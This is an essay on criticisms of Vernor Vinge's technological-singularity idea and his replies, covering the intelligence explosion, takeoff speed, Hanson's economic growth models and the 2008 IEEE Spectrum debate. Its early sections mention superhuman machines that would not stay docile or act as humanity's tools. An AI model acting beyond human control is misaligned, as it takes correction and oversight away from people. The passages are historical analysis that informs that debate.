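# Criticisms of Vernor Vinge's singularity and his replies

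## What did Vinge claim, and which parts are disputed?

Vernor Vinge used "technological singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change in history that follows from it. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000 and wrote science fiction, including the Hugo-winning novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*. Other people have used "singularity" for related ideas, and much of the criticism directed at Vinge is actually about those ideas.

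Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he first used the term in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. His short column in the magazine Omni followed in January 1983. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Earlier, in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, only faster. Vinge himself thought the superhuman mind was the essential part, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb.

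### The argument of 1993

Vinge set out the full argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) begins with four routes to a superhuman mind. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural brain. Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since one could fail and leave the others open. In a later interview with Richard Marshall, *time will tell*, he listed a fifth, "Digital Gaia", in which the world's embedded microprocessors together become a superhuman being.

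Vinge based his date largely on hardware, which the first three routes depend on. Computers had improved steadily for decades, and he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Experts gave similar dates for the hardware. At a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants expected hardware as powerful as a human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. But Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and thought self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware well beyond the brain's power. His prediction is therefore bolder than the workshop's, because it has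 to allow time for this further delay as well as for the hardware to match the brain.

Vinge argued that progress would speed up once superhuman minds drove it, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include making still more intelligent minds at still shorter intervals. The statistician I. J. Good had published the same reasoning in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

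Vinge quoted Good at length and credited him with capturing the essence of the runaway. He had not started from Good's paper, though. In a 2007 interview, Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he said he had probably not found it until the 1990s. He disagreed with Good's idea of a docile machine, and wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

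Vinge's argument depends largely on that comparison with animals. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He drew conclusions about both speed and understanding from this analogy. Developments that people had placed a million years off might come within a century, and the old rules might stop applying "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the problem of understanding, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached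 it soon, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond it.

Vinge called a mind like ours that runs very fast "weak superhumanity", and something more than that "strong superhumanity". He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed would not reach a human insight even in a thousand years of living as a dog. In *Technological Singularity*, the version published in the Whole Earth Review, Vinge (1993) imagined strongly superhuman beings that could copy and merge pieces of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. His claim that we cannot know what lies beyond the singularity depends on strong superhumanity. A fast human mind would be alarming, but a patient human could in principle follow its thoughts.

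Vinge added that if any of this is possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else makes it first.

### Why "singularity"?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The best-known examples involve infinity. For instance, 1/*x* grows without limit as *x* approaches zero from above. But a function can also have a singularity where it stays finite. The graph of the absolute value of *x* is two straight lines that meet in a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. Extending the left-hand line past that corner gives wrong answers.

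In his 1998 written replies to critics, Vinge described a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He denied that anything becomes infinite, and conceded that the word's suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness. Vinge (2005) explained in a talk that September that he took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less predictable. He did not claim that the borrowing proved anything, and he told Blaschke that his mathematical background gave him no special qualification for reaching such conclusions.

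The objection that nothing in nature grows forever does not apply to Vinge's claim. Even the "exponential runaway" of his 1993 essay does not require anything to become infinite, since an exponential quantity is finite at every date. A stronger objection is that progress might slow down before machines far surpass us.

### The 1998 discussion and the smaller claim

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to examine any part of it properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he says that he invited 34 people to comment on the concept. Thirteen did, including the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and Vinge answered them. Hanson had also invited Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but neither was among the thirteen. The argument continued from 6 to 20 September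 1998 in an open discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

Vinge remarked that people usually doubted whether anyone could build a human-equivalent mind at all, while his critics in the 1998 exchange most often attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. These critics therefore challenged the later steps of his argument far more than the first.

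In his replies, Vinge reduced the idea to two claims: that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Much of the 1993 essay is missing here. The window from 2005 to 2030 has become "another few years", and a firm expectation has become "plausible". Speed isn't mentioned, so the runaway is gone. What was unknowable is now only less understandable, which is a matter of degree. On 16 September an exasperated Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, told the mailing list that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but that they were not part of his concept and he was unwilling to defend them.

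Hanson was right about the concept, since a person who rejects both the date and the runaway could accept the two points. But the charge that Vinge would not defend the rest is too harsh, at least over the longer run. In the 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that he expected a very fast transition. He also said that his intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, though a more level-headed view had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He repeated the original window to Reason in 2007 and again in a talk (Vinge 2010). He had dropped these claims from the definition but kept them as opinions, and critics may fairly hold him to them.

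Vinge later described the speed of the transition with two terms that have since become standard. By his definitions, a soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and gives no obvious warning. (Others use the terms more loosely, counting anything up to some months as hard and anything up to some decades as soft.) He considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and dreaded it because it would be more like an earthquake than a social change and would leave no time for planning. He thought it might happen, for example, as the climax of a military arms race.

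Vinge gave two reasons for thinking so in a 2008 essay, in a passage that Gizmodo reproduced. One was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. The other was again the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals. Both give his view only limited support. A worm copies itself, which is easier than improving itself. The rise of humans suggests that change after the transition would be fast by our standards, but not that the transition would be over in a week.

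### Vinge and Kurzweil

Many readers know the singularity from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, he defined it as an amplification of our intelligence by merging with the non-biological intelligence we are creating. He bases his forecast on the growth of information technology, which he said doubles in power every year. From such trends he derives dates, including 2045 for the singularity. He also suggests that people whose minds become software could be immortal.

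Vinge distrusted that method. In an April 2005 talk, he advised computer professionals not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection (Vinge, 2005). He recommended working out several plausible futures, or scenarios, to prepare for them and recognise their early signs. The singularity was one of the four he presented. He was also much less reassuring than Kurzweil. In the 1993 essay, he named human extinction as a possible outcome. He allowed that endless life might be achievable, but in the Whole Earth Review text he doubted how much fellow-feeling a mind that had grown for long enough could have with the person it once was.

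The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who had been one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, sorted the field into three schools. He associated Kurzweil with accelerating change along predictable curves, Vinge with an "event horizon" beyond which prediction fails, and Good and himself with the intelligence explosion. He pointed out that the three schools contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099 assumes both that people can predict a world of superhuman minds and that those minds will make progress at the same pace as human engineers.

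This division is helpful but slightly too neat for the 1993 essay, which draws on all three schools. Vinge based his date on the hardware trend, expected a runaway growth in intelligence as Good did, and used a comparison with animals to argue that the outcome would be unknowable. His warning against extrapolation therefore also counts against the range of dates he predicted.

The confusion of Vinge's claim with Kurzweil's has still shaped the criticism. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) treated the singularity as the logical conclusion of exponential technological growth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson directed his sceptical post *The Singularity Is Far* at Kurzweil's book. Objections to the idea of living for ever inside a computer don't affect Vinge's argument, while objections to predicting the future from a hardware curve affect only his date.

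### The 2008 issue and the claims in dispute

Nordmann was writing for IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large engineers' association, which devoted its June 2008 issue to the singularity. Jason Kottke's blog post *The singularity* soon described the issue as being about "Kurzweil's idea". According to Nanowerk's announcement, *The singularity* (2008), the editors felt that the debate too rarely involved real argument and was too fixated on avoiding death. They invited half a dozen contributors, most of whom had not publicly taken a side. Hanson wrote on economics, Rodney Brooks on robots, and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi on consciousness.

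Glenn Zorpette's introduction to *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008) was sceptical, as was its essay by the science writer John Horgan on how little neuroscientists understand of the brain. In shorter statements, the psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in a coming singularity, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. Vinge, who had the last word, stood by 2030, provided no catastrophe stops progress first. These critics mainly disputed whether machines will equal a human mind any time soon, the point that Hanson's group had challenged least.

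Critics often confuse whether superhuman intelligence is possible with whether it will arrive by 2030. Hofstadter accepted that it is possible but denied that it will come that soon. Runaway improvement is a separate claim, because superhuman machines could appear on Vinge's schedule and then improve slowly if experiments, factories or money held them back. The claim that the future will be unknowable does not depend on speed either. People might be baffled by a world that took fifty years to change, or understand fairly well one that changed in a month. The charge that the singularity is a "rapture" for nerds concerns why people believe in it. Showing that believers are wishful would leave the other questions open, since hopes sometimes come true.

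## Will superhuman intelligence arrive, and will it arrive soon?

Few contributors to the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum thought superhuman machines were impossible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks regarded people as machines and saw no reason in principle why engineers could not reproduce their workings in silicon and steel, though he strongly suspected this would not happen before 2030. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, expected machines more intelligent than humans and thought they might come quickly. Hofstadter conceded that it might happen someday. Pinker, the firmest sceptic, mainly attacked the reasons people gave for believing in a singularity.

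### Failed visions and fast computers

Pinker wrote that there is "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to imagine a future does not make it likely, or even possible. The futurists of his childhood had promised domed cities, underwater cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, none of which had arrived. He also argued that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

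The first argument is sound, but it only counts against someone who offers a vivid picture as evidence. Vinge gave reasons, though they may be weak: a hardware trend and several separate routes to the same result.

Most of the things on Pinker's list, such as domed cities, probably failed because too few people wanted to pay for them, not because they broke any law of nature. The comparison therefore depends on whether people want intelligent machines enough to keep paying for the work. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but thought it unlikely in practice because nobody would have the sustained motivation to build one. Vinge had argued in 1993 that the economic and military advantages of automation would make it impossible to stop. Vinge was right on this point, as several large companies now compete to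 build the most capable general-purpose AI, and governments treat it as a strategic technology.

Selected examples can make forecasting look good or bad, so a list of failed forecasts needs the successful ones beside it. Pinker left out the moon landings, which writers had imagined long before any rocket reached orbit. Costello, who interviewed Vinge for a Stanford medical magazine in 2012, picked a success instead. Vinge's 2006 novel *Rainbows End* had described eyewear that overlays data on the world, and Google was about to launch such glasses. They then failed with consumers, so the example is only a partial success.

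Earlier forecasts about AI make a fairer comparison. In *Artificial brains are imminent not*, Horgan recalled that pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon had been announcing artificial brains for decades. Platt had made the same complaint before 1993. It was a good reason to doubt any date as close as 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt that superhuman intelligence would ever arrive, since premature forecasts could easily come before a correct one. Horgan himself allowed that the prophecies might come true someday. Brooks later found a better way to deal with bad forecasts. In January 2018 he attached dates to a long list of predictions, and he scores them publicly as they fall due, as he explains in *Predictions Scorecard*. Anyone can check Vinge's dates in the same way, but Pinker gave none.

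Vinge already agreed with the point about processing power, having warned in 1993 that the software would be tricky. Events soon supported both men. Horgan's 2008 article used an estimate of one quadrillion synapses, the junctions between brain cells, each handling about ten signals a second. That gives the brain ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan noted that supercomputers would pass this figure within a decade if trends continued, and Fujitsu's K computer passed it in 2011. The roboticist Hans Moravec had projected in 1988 that hardware of roughly human power would exist by 2010, so his forecast was good, at least on this estimate. But no humanlike mind appeared in 2011, because nobody knew how to write the software for one.

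### How much do engineers need to know about the brain?

Hofstadter gave a different reason for doubt. He thought life and intelligence are far more complex than the singularity's enthusiasts believed, so he doubted it would happen "in the next couple of centuries". He didn't explain the figure, but Horgan's article contains the sort of detail that would support it.

Horgan (2008) pointed out in *The Consciousness Conundrum* that the Society for Neuroscience had grown from 500 members in 1970 to almost 40,000, yet the neuroscientist Eric Kandel told him that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. A central difficulty is the neural code, the rules by which the firing of brain cells represents information. Some researchers thought the rate of firing carried the information, others the precise timing, and others the synchronised firing of many cells. The neurobiologist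 Steven Rose suspected that the brain also computes at levels above and below the single cell, through genes and hormones for instance. If so, its computing power could exceed the usual estimates by many orders of magnitude, and forecasts that depend on matching its hardware would need later dates.

This is a strong argument against copying a person's mind into a computer. Horgan's updated version, Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, rules out both such uploading and the merging of brains with machines until scientists crack the code. The argument also applies to Vinge's route through intimate interfaces between people and computers, at least in its more ambitious forms. It works against plain AI only if engineers must understand the brain before they can equal it. There was already reason to doubt that in 2008, since a chess computer had beaten the world champion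 in 1997 although nobody knew how a grandmaster's brain chooses a move.

Brooks raised a deeper worry, that computation may not be the right way to think about what brains do. In his essay for the issue, *Signs of the Singularity*, Vinge conceded that if people are profoundly wrong about the nature of thought, this "could be a showstopper", but added that the relevant research covers much more than formal computation. This partly answers Brooks. A drug that sharpens human thinking might work whatever thinking turns out to be, so Vinge's biomedical route could still lead to superhuman intelligence even if AI could not. But Vinge had based his date on computers, and without them he would have had little reason to expect superhuman intelligence by 2030.

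The critics also tended to treat consciousness as part of what engineers had to build. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to the issue, called a conscious machine the central idea of every version of the singularity. It said the short timetable grossly overestimated the speed of progress, partly because researchers knew almost nothing about how the brain creates consciousness. Vinge had invited this reading in 1993 by writing of computers that are "awake", but his later wording did not require machines to be conscious. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which a machine might do with or without inner experience. In the 2008 essay, he imagined researchers explaining one feature of mind after another until nothing remained but devices smarter than we are, and wrote that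 this would be the singularity.

### Trends and the shoreline

Nordmann denied that technology is accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while he, born in 1956, could point mainly to computers and the contraceptive pill. He thought the sharp rise after about 1750 in the familiar chart of productivity shows the spread of capitalism rather than faster invention.

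This comparison measures how much inventions changed ordinary lives, which is reasonable but has little to do with whether one particular technology will reach a threshold. A reader called TomC made much the same point in an online comment on Nordmann's essay. He wrote that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and that the real question is whether people can assemble enough processing power to create an AI that improves itself.

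Nordmann's second objection is better. Moore's law, by which computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, held partly because chip manufacturers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it. Enthusiasts applied the same curve to fields where nobody had such a plan. In 2002, for example, people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Some concluded that these interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that they had ignored how hard users must concentrate to send each bit, which faster electronics would not change.

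Vinge accepted much of this, writing that using trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment". He used two trends, the growing complexity of life and the improvement of hardware, to argue only that a singularity was possible. He also said the hardware trend would continue only as long as programmers found good uses for faster chips, because otherwise people would stop paying for them.

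Yet Vinge stood by 2030 in the same essay. If trends cannot support a forecast, it is hard to see what made 2030 more likely than 2080. He was entitled to a hunch, but Nordmann's criticism applies to any confidence Vinge drew from hardware trends.

Hawkins was more skeptical of runaway growth in machine intelligence than of superhuman machines arriving at all. He argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, so a bigger brain or a better algorithm does not produce a smarter mind by itself, and that exponential growth always runs into limits of matter, energy and time. His point about training describes today's AI well, since models learn from enormous quantities of text and long practice on tasks. But once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, so each copy doesn't have to gain the experience separately, as each person does.

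Vinge borrowed an image from Hanson and suggested watching a shoreline instead of a curve. The land stands for tasks that only humans can do, and the water for tasks that machines can do. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the 1900s it had become an archipelago. Vinge proposed asking whether any of it is safe from further flooding.

The blog post *Are Machines Replacing Humans?* explains that the effect of better machines also depends on the slope of the land in Hanson's drawing. Better machines mostly make human work more valuable where the land is steep, but as it flattens out, each further rise in the water replaces more of that work. Slow replacement so far is therefore not a reliable sign of how quickly machines will replace human work later.

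The shoreline has an advantage over Moore's law and Pinker's list because people can check it, provided they name the tasks in advance. Otherwise a sceptic can always decide afterwards that a task a machine has just learned never required intelligence. Some of the 2008 contributors did name tasks. Brooks listed four abilities that any true general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed asking a machine to describe concisely what was happening in a picture, which no machine then came close to doing.

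### Hofstadter and Pinker after 2008

In his IEEE Spectrum statement, Hofstadter said the singularity would have enormous consequences because the highest sentient beings on the planet would no longer be human. The same month, Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quoted an interview in which he said that a world with AI would be "too alien" for him and that he preferred computers to remain very stupid. He therefore found it comforting to predict that the singularity was far off.

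Hofstadter had lost that comfort by June 2023, when he described the change to the podcaster Amy Jo Kim in the interview *Doug Hofstadter*. He said it was traumatic to watch some of his core beliefs collapse, and that he now thought AI would soon eclipse human beings. In the passage quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said the accelerating progress had caught him off guard, and compared the feeling to terror at "an oncoming tsunami". He was unsure whether AI would destroy humanity but found it conceivable. He had once expected AI to take hundreds of years, according to the chapter titles in Lifeboat Foundation's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on why today's AI terrifies him*.

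The change was less sudden than it looked. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had voiced similar fears in private since at least 2014, while energetically criticising the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public. Besides his date, he also revised his view of the mind's complexity, which had been his whole argument in 2008. He told Kim that the human mind now seemed less mysterious and less impenetrably complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book that made his name.

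Arguably he went too far, because a machine might match human performance by simpler means and leave the mind as complex as ever. But then the mind's complexity was never a good reason to expect a delay of centuries.

Pinker's later remarks are easy to misread because many of them concern danger rather than timing. On timing, he said in the *Steven Pinker* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that silicon could in principle do whatever a human brain does. He thought size alone would not give a neural network structure and knowledge, though suitable engineering might. This is milder than his earlier "not the slightest reason", but he gave no date and did not withdraw the earlier statement.

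Pinker has been much firmer about danger. He argued, in a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, that intelligence does not imply a will to power, and that people confuse the two because they happen to go together in humans. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he complained that the AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined outlandish machines without obvious safeguards and then announced that safeguards were necessary. Someone could accept all of this and still expect superhuman intelligence by 2030, so evidence of rapid progress in AI does not answer Pinker's arguments about danger.

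### What AI could do by December 2026

By late 2026, AI had reached many of the milestones that the 2008 contributors had set. Ordinary chatbots could describe photographs on request, which was Koch and Tononi's test for consciousness, though few people now think that passing it settles that question. The same chatbots used language far better than the four-year-old Brooks had chosen as a benchmark. Success with words and pictures is little evidence, however, that machines can match the dexterity of his six-year-old. Gordon Moore, the author of Moore's law, had also mentioned fingers in explaining his scepticism in 2008, but dexterity is not clearly among the intellectual and creative dimensions that Vinge had in mind.

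AI systems also often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Pinker's 2008 sentence is therefore no longer defensible as a description of the evidence. Horgan may still be right that scientists are far from understanding the neural code, but engineers achieved these results without that understanding.

None of this is superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense, and creative ability is especially hard to assess. Users can test a program by running it, but no similar test can show that a novel is better than any a person could write.

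In March 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and it had not arrived by March 2023. His outer limit of 2030 has not passed, and it looks far less eccentric now than it did to most of his fellow contributors in 2008. But he may have been wrong about how superhuman intelligence would arrive. He wrote in 2008 that computers would be as smart as humans "but only briefly", as though they would match humans in everything at about the same time and then surpass them. So far machines have matched humans in different abilities at very different times. A computer could beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, but in 2008 none came close to describing a picture as people do.

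## Would progress run away, and would the result be beyond our understanding?

Vinge expected superhuman minds to build still smarter minds in less and less time. In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind would probably start to appear within a century but doubted that they would improve themselves faster and faster.

People who expect runaway progress often picture an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to make the next improvement sooner. Hanson objected that this assumes the next improvement is no harder than the last. Engineers tend to make the easy improvements first, so later ones may take longer even though the engineer is smarter.

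An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose each step makes the engineer 1% smarter, the first step takes a month, and a mind that is 1% smarter works 1% faster. If the steps never get harder, each takes slightly less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into 101 months. If each step is 1% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, so every step takes a month. If each step is 2% harder, the steps slowly lengthen and growth is roughly linear, with the engineer gaining about 1% of its starting intelligence every month.

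| Extra difficulty per step | First doubling of intelligence | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| 1% | 70 months | 70 months | 70 months |
| 2% | 100 months | 200 months | 390 months |

Vinge never claimed that intelligence would become infinite, so he needs the top row to hold only until intelligence is far above the human level.

Hanson gave several examples of improvement that did not speed up. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Average IQ scores rose at a steady pace over the twentieth century. Computers helped engineers design chips, yet Moore's law didn't accelerate, because the chips became harder to design.

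The chip example is the most relevant, because those engineers used their own products to make better ones. It resembles the middle row of the table. The other examples concern people, whose brains stay much the same however much they learn. A machine that could change its own design might escape that limit, though it could run into others.

### Faster minds and slower economies

Hanson also thought people were confusing a jump in output with faster growth. If quicker minds halve the time a calculation takes, some goods become cheaper to make and output rises once, but the economy need not grow any faster afterwards.

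On 7 September 1998, Hanson told the mailing list that he read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. He said history didn't seem to fit this claim. Growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed, and it had hardly changed since, though computers had become vastly faster. Another participant, Hal Finney, replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter, because their total power was small compared with that of human brains. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate and kept improving at their current rate, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge.

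A few months earlier, Hanson (1998) had explained in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* why one rapidly improving technology rarely speeds up a whole economy. Production needs land, energy, skilled labour, official permission and other inputs, and whichever improves most slowly limits the gains from the rest. For example, even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the short-term effect would be small, because consumers pay mostly for its transport.

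The paper includes a small model of what very fast growth would require. People save more only if they expect higher returns. In the model, the worst project that anyone funds must earn a yearly return of

A = (*p* − *an*) / (*i* − *as*)

where *s* is the share of capital that people use to make more capital, *i* is the share of a project's return that the investor keeps, *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, *n* is population growth, and *a* is aversion to risk, which Hanson set at 1. The economy then grows at *s* times A. His figures for 1995 were roughly *p* = 3%, *n* = 1.4%, *i* = 50% and *s* = 34%, which give a return of 10% and growth of 3.4% a year. If *s* rose to 45%, the return would be 32% and the economy would grow by about 14% a year, doubling in around five years.

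The model therefore allows very fast growth, but only if technology supplies enough projects with such returns. A new technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital. Hanson thought that none had yet done so, though all technologies together might bring fast growth in about a century and a half. He based this estimate on the ratio of *s* to *i*, which had risen from about 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995. If that trend continued, around 2150 the ratio would approach 100%, the level at which the model allows very fast growth.

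### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

Max More reached a similar conclusion without a model. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he didn't see why it would quickly lead to anything much smarter. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to raise themselves to a higher level. A very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and institutions. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with great improvements in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

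The comparison with cognitive scientists is weak because a scientist cannot make a thousand copies of herself, or alter her own brain and test the result the same afternoon. Max More allowed that a large number of superhuman minds would make change faster, and copying could easily supply that number. His point about experiments is stronger, because extra copies of a mind do not make a clinical trial finish sooner.

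Vinge gave part of an answer in his replies to other commentators. Gregory Benford had argued that superhumans would still depend on everyone else for their physical needs, but Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. He also expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that people would adopt them even where they had invested heavily in older ones. This makes slow adoption less of an obstacle, but it doesn't explain how anyone would build the first new factories within days.

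In the 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, Vinge imagined a research group trying variations on a general theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. As evidence that the transition could be that fast, he cited fast-spreading malicious code and the rise of humans, the same analogy with evolution he had used in 1993.

The rise of humans is a poor example of a transition that takes hours. Hanson estimates that our ancestors' population doubled only about once every 250,000 years while they lived by hunting and gathering. Growth became fast by modern standards only with farming and industry, which people developed with much the same brains. If human history is a guide, a new kind of mind can exist for a very long time before it transforms the world.

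Vinge told Max More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He also described how the runaway might fail, under a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". In that scenario, the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount of effectiveness. Large systems keep failing because nobody can manage their complexity. On 15 September 1998, he called it foolish to bet but ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome and this kind of failure as the second most likely.

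He suggested judging which was coming by how programmers built their most powerful systems. If they kept engineering deterministic systems, he would bet on failure, but if they turned to unpredictable, more biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way. Today's leading AI models fit the second description, since developers train them instead of writing out their abilities line by line.

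### Hanson's jumps in growth

Hanson does not believe in gradual change, though his objections make him sound as if he does. During the 1998 debate, he was drafting *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which described the history of world output as a combination of three modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate is roughly steady within each mode and changes abruptly from one to the next.

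Hanson presented the idea to a wider audience ten years later in *Economics of the Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. After farming began, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, growing about 250 times as fast as the hunter population had. Industry made growth about 60 times as fast again, with world output doubling about every 15 years. Each change took much less time than the previous economy had needed to double. Hanson called these changes singularities and thought there might be another.

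If the next jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up by between 60 and 250 times. Hanson wrote that an economy doubling every 15 years or so would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". That doesn't follow from his figures, since dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks and dividing it by 60 gives three months. His answer would require an economy that already doubled about every six years, which gives a range of roughly one to five weeks. The correction makes little difference to the argument, since an economy that doubled every three months would still grow 16-fold in a year.

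He also estimated that if the change were like the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Few people living through this would call it gradual, but it would be a soft takeoff by Vinge's definition because it would take years.

Hanson proposed a cause that meets the conditions in his earlier paper. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most human labour would affect nearly everything the economy produces. He thought the most likely way to build them was to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Companies could then make trained workers in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a child, and their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing.

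None of this requires a machine to be smarter than a person or to improve itself. Hanson and Vinge therefore disagree more about what would cause rapid change than about whether it could happen. Vinge attributes it to the creation of a mind that surpasses ours, while Hanson thinks ordinary minds would be enough if they were cheap to copy.

The historical argument is much weaker than the economic one. It extrapolates from two jumps, and its figures for the hunting era depend on estimates of prehistoric population. Hanson called it foolish to be confident that the pattern would continue, but also foolish to ignore it. The magazine overstated his confidence. In a blog post that June, he noted that his last draft said our grandchildren's economy "may" follow such a discontinuity, while the printed version said he expected one.

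Later researchers have taken the evidence from long-run growth seriously. An essay from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to study output, instead of population, over so long a period. A separate Open Philanthropy review considers the objection that growth of 30% a year is far higher than any yet observed. It concludes that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase in the growth rate, given how much growth has sped up over history.

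### Has anything sped up?

By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work of improving AI, as Good and Vinge had expected. This alone does not show a runaway, since the research could in principle have gone no faster. Even if it did speed up, a runaway would require the pace to keep rising, and it could instead rise once and then stay level for a long time.

The world economy had not sped up by 2025. It grew by about 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate output takes more than twenty years to double. Max More would have expected this delay. Neither Hanson nor Vinge expected explosive growth until machines could do most of what people do, so the delay isn't evidence against them.

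### Goldfish, butterflies and people

Vinge also claimed that people could no more understand superhumans than goldfish can understand people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought, while humans have general language and can use it to describe almost anything, including minds unlike their own. He saw little reason to think that superhumans would depend on ideas nobody could explain to us. Even if one person could not understand all the details, a group might, as groups already do with systems too complex for any single member.

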